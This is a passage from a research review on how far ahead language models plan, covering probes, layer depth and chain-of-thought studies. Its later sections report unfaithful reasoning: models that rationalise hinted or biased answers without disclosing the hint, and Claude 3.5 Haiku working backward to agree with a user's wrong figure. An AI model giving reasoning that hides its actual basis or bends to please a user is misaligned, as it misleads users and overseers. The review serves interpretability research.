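|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Noun features at "is", Qwen-3 | "An" became more or less likely | Forward and backward, one token beyond the next |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Sound features at the end of line one, Qwen-3 | New rhyme in about 40% at 14 billion parameters | Forward, or a later look back; little backward |
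| Maar and colleagues | Rhyme word or line break, 23 models | Rhyme changed in all; line break mattered clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Some backward in all; stored information in two sizes of Gemma |
| Ma and Rui | Rhyme word or line break, 14 models | Line break mattered only in Gemma-3-27B | Forward in one model; backward not tested |
| Jacopin | Line break, four models up to 2.6 billion parameters | Next word changed, rhyme didn't | None at the line break |
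| Nainani and colleagues | Features for later tokens in code, Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 60 tasks met their criteria | Forward and backward in some programs, with doubtful cases |

On this reading, most of the results are compatible. The word "universal" fits the finding that every model's rhyme depends on the end of the first line, and perhaps the weaker finding that the words before a rhyme tend to suit it. It doesn't fit a plan stored at the line break, which appears in only a few of the models tested. Jacopin also questions how well the 23 models can be compared, because every steering vector was multiplied by 1.5 even though the original lengths ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Some of that variation may reflect larger hidden states in Gemma, but it still makes small differences between models hard to trust.

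None of these studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma are available. The article task, the couplets and the line break all gave stronger results in at least some larger models, so the failures in small models are a poor guide to what the best open models do now.

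## How plans extend across many tokens

The experiments on rhymes and articles measured what a model works out internally before it writes a word. But a model can also write a plan down and read it back. Suppose a user asks for a report on a proposed bus route, and the model begins by listing cost, passenger numbers, objections and recommendation. Two thousand tokens later, the model can still use attention to retrieve "objections" from the list and start that part of the report. At each word, the network may need to work out only which item it has reached and how to continue the sentence.

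*What's the Plan?* calls a plan implicit when the model holds it in hidden states and explicit when the model has written it out. An explicit plan can guide later text for as long as it stays within reach of the model's attention, even if each forward pass plans only a word or two ahead. In the Hangman experiment, models kept to their secret words far more often when they could reread their private notes.

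The model still has to work out what to put in the list, and the list helps only if the model follows it.

### What a fixed number of layers limits

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, make a stronger argument than the slogan that language models think only one token ahead. They write that a system that "takes constant time to produce the next token" cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is the question of whether a given theorem follows from a given set of statements in first-order logic. A program can search for a proof and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end. No fixed amount of time is therefore enough for every question of this kind. Yet a language model answers "yes" or "no" about as quickly for a hard theorem as for an easy one, so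 it can't be searching for as long as each theorem requires.

The number of layers in a model limits how many sequential steps it can perform in one pass. As the text gets longer, attention has more positions to compare and each token takes somewhat longer, but the number of layers stays the same. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. If each step of a 100-step calculation needs the result of the one before, a network that performs one step per layer needs 100 layers, however many token positions it processes in parallel. The key-value cache doesn't remove this limit, because a result that first appears at layer 40 of one position is available to later positions only from layer 41 up.

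Writing the result down helps because the token is fed back into the first layer of the network. With L layers and T written tokens before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from L to L × (T + 1). Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so 100 written tokens raise its maximum from 64 steps to about 6,500.

This limit applies to the number of steps, not to the distance in tokens. A model may need only a single lookup to work out a word a hundred tokens away, yet be unable to work out the next token if it is the answer to a long calculation. The chess network Leela looks several moves ahead with only 15 layers. A conventional chess program limited to one second per move also searches ahead in constant time, though it can't solve every position.

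Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the reply that models can reason in writing. They answer in a footnote that prompting or training a model to write out its steps changes the original prompt or training. That is true, and it matters for what the model can do in one pass, but not for what it can do by generating text, since the written steps are ordinary output.

Kambhampati and colleagues also report scores on planning puzzles. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems about stacking blocks, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. GPT-4's score fell from 210 to 1. They conclude that the models were retrieving approximate plans from memory. This is good evidence about the models of early 2024, but a wrong plan doesn't show how far ahead a model computed. Maar and colleagues accept that the constant-time argument applies to implicit planning, but reply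 that a model could still plan in a simpler, heuristic way, as people do when they speak.

### Where the answer appears in written reasoning

If a model works out part of its answer by writing steps, it may not have the answer until it has written most of them. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Liyan Xu and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems each. They saved hidden states while a model wrote its reasoning, and trained a small network, Tele-Lens, to use a single state to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. They used Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

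The clearest result comes from Parity, the task of deciding whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. Without written steps, the models did little better than guessing. Limited depth alone may not explain this. A network could in principle combine the digits in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, getting through a thousand digits in ten rounds, but training evidently didn't teach these models to do this.

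When the models counted in writing, Tele-Lens gave the correct answer these probabilities:

| Position in the written count | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The whole list is in the prompt, so after the second-last digit each model had to check only one more digit to get the answer. That should be easy within a single pass, but the hidden states showed no sign that either model had done it. Perhaps training does little to encourage a model to compute a step early when it is about to write that step anyway.

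Tele-Lens reads one position at a time, so it could miss an answer that the model has spread over several. This possibility is serious because *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes on single tokens did hardly better than chance at predicting a reasoning model's final answer, while a probe that combined many tokens succeeded. On Parity, though, the models also failed when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, so they probably didn't have the answer at the start.

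The other measurements also suggest a short horizon. In the trained model, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined, and it held up for later tokens only on tasks with a repetitive layout, such as counting. Qwen3-32B was much less predictable.

Predictions of the reasoning's length were reliable on Parity and on an addition task, but in both tasks a longer list needs more steps. The predictions were poor when the model had to find out whether two points lay on the same loop, a task in which the length of the input doesn't indicate how many steps are needed. This supports the suspicion that Dong and colleagues' probes could have predicted response length partly from features of the question.

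On easier multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, however, Tele-Lens could often identify the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. It was less accurate than the model was when answering without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a gist rather than a precise plan. They also let Qwen3-32B skip the rest of its reasoning when Tele-Lens was confident after five tokens. The model did so on 16.2 per cent of the common-sense questions and none of the Parity problems, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

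### Plans that form during writing

A model that starts without a plan may form one along the way. Yan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model produced 69 lists of 60 guesses at temperature zero, and each list began with a different height between 151 and 220 cm.

The researchers then tried to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states. If φ_t is the hidden state at position t and y is the number Δ tokens later, they fitted

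y_(t+Δ) = φ_t · ω + b

with a method that sets many of the weights ω to zero. They measured planning strength by R², the share of the variation in y that the formula accounts for. An R² of 0 means the hidden state is no help, and 1 means a perfect fit. In both models, R² fell steeply as the distance grew.

Next they fixed the distance at eight tokens, the position of the third guess after each comma, and fitted a separate formula at every comma. R² rose as the list grew, reaching nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1.0 for Qwen.

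Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A prompt written by a person differs from what the model would write itself, so at first many continuations seem plausible and the model relies on its general expectations. As the model writes, its own words narrow the possibilities, and its plan shifts before settling. On this account, the model does plan early, but its early plan fails to predict later tokens because the model has since replaced it. Measuring the planning horizon at the start of a response would therefore underestimate how far ahead the model plans in the middle.

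The rising R² is weaker evidence of a firmer plan than it looks. The researchers fitted each formula to only 69 lists, with thousands of numbers in every hidden state available as inputs, and they report no test on lists they had held back. The lists themselves may also have become more predictable. A model at temperature zero can fall into a loop, such as 170, 165, 180, 170, 165, 180, and then its next several guesses can be predicted from the last few. The prompt asked for random people to discourage such patterns, but without a comparison to a predictor that uses only the earlier guesses, we can't tell whether the plan became firmer or the text became easier to predict.

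A second experiment tested whether unfamiliar text causes the false start. The models received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and continued the list with 64 of their own. They then continued a list containing only their own 64 numbers. If the explanation is right, the first new number should be closer to μ the second time. With μ = 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original sample and 9.4 after its own. But Llama's first number was significantly closer to μ the second time in only three of the seven conditions, and significantly further away in two. Qwen showed no significant difference in any of them.

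The idea that plans form during writing doesn't depend on this study. The Parity result supports it more directly, because the answer there became readable only when the written count reached the last digit.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model can reach an answer before it writes the steps that seem to produce it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls this post-hoc reasoning and tests for it by cutting off the written reasoning after each sentence and checking what the model would answer. If later sentences don't change the answer, the model probably isn't relying on them.

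Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They trained probes on the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

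| Task | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with written steps | AUC before the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | 90% | 89% | 0.996 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 |
| Judging statements about sport | 78% | 89% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to read where the steps did not improve accuracy, and hardest in logical deduction, where they helped most. In the other four models, the AUC for logical deduction was between 0.69 and 0.78.

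Some of these scores may reflect clues in the question, since Cox and colleagues didn't compare the probes with a predictor that reads only text. But they also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on questions the models had answered correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, so the models usually didn't need the written reasoning. Early answers weren't always final, though, since every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms when the researchers inserted reasoning that contained a mistake.

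Larger reasoning models show a similar split. Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, they compared a probe's prediction, the model's answer when forced to stop, and a prediction by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, based on the text so far. On MMLU, a test mostly of factual recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed any conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

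Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and Gemini improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so the visible reasoning kept pace with the internal answer on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the text lagged behind even on the harder questions. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

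No single number of tokens describes how far ahead models plan in these results. A model may have the answer to a factual question ready hundreds of tokens before writing it, but in Parity, the answer wasn't readable even one counted digit in advance.

Models can also decide early which action to take. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an outside tool, such as a search function, or reply directly. Probes predicted the choice before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. These early predictions agreed with those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time. The probes became less accurate soon after the reasoning started and recovered by the end, so the models may have reconsidered in between.

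### Whether the steps lead up to the answer

An answer that is ready early counts as backward planning only if it also shapes the steps in between, as "accountant" shapes "an".

Maar and colleagues argue that older research already shows planning across many tokens. They cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations rationalising those answers. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who extended the finding to reasoning models in 2025. When the models in the 2025 study used a hint, they said so less than 20 per cent of the time, according to Cox and colleagues. Maar and colleagues reason that a model must already be considering the suggested answer before it writes the explanation, and that the explanation depends on that answer.

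The difficulty is the same as with the rhyme word. The hint stays in the prompt, so the model can look back at it at every step and doesn't need to store a plan. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used the same design on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert had chosen A. They could read the hinted option from the hidden states at the start of the reasoning, hardly at all in the middle, and again near the end, even in responses that never mentioned the hint.

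This pattern fits a model that returns to the hint when it answers, although the probes read single positions and could have missed something in the middle. The probes could also read the hinted option at the end when the model had rejected it, so finding the hint in a hidden state doesn't mean the model plans to follow it. Before any reasoning, probes could predict whether the hint would change the model's answer, which is better evidence of an early decision. They did this about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning.

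In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without a hint, using 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, usually a sound answer because the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina. It also answered "no" to the second question 126 times. In one of those responses, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

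The model may have chosen "no" first and then produced a reason to fit it. Arcuschin and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because probes found some of the bias before the reasoning began, but they acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causality. The wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then lead it to the answer. GPT-4o-mini gave systematically inconsistent answers on 13 per cent of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on only 0.04 per cent.

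Steering tests causality more directly. Cox and colleagues added the direction their probes had found to the models' activations. This often changed the models' answers, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one example, a model that had correctly judged a statement about Lionel Messi implausible wrote, when steered, that he was a basketball player and called the statement plausible. The false premise prepared for the new answer, as backward planning requires. In other cases, the model still stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so its steps did not prepare for the answer.

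Esakkiraja and colleagues obtained similar results with tool calls. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally responded that it couldn't. Under steering, it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. At the strongest settings, steering towards a tool call succeeded in up to 62 per cent of cases in Qwen3-4B and 79 per cent in GLM-Z1-9B, while steering with a direction from an unrelated task had no effect.

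Both teams steered the models at every token of the reasoning, so the vector could have influenced each sentence and the final answer directly. Cox and colleagues recognise this problem. They also had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

An example from Claude 3.5 Haiku is more convincing. A user asked for help with a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Suppressing its features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8. Claude could have copied the 4 from the prompt, but to get 0.8 it had to plan backward from the user's answer, through a multiplication it hadn't yet written.

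To test whether models do the same with their own answers, researchers could change the hidden states only at the last token before the reasoning. They could then remove the final answer and ask a separate reader which answer the steps support. If the model's answer changed but the steps still supported the old one, the early state would be a forward plan. If the steps now supported the new answer, the model would have written its reasoning to fit an answer chosen before the reasoning began.
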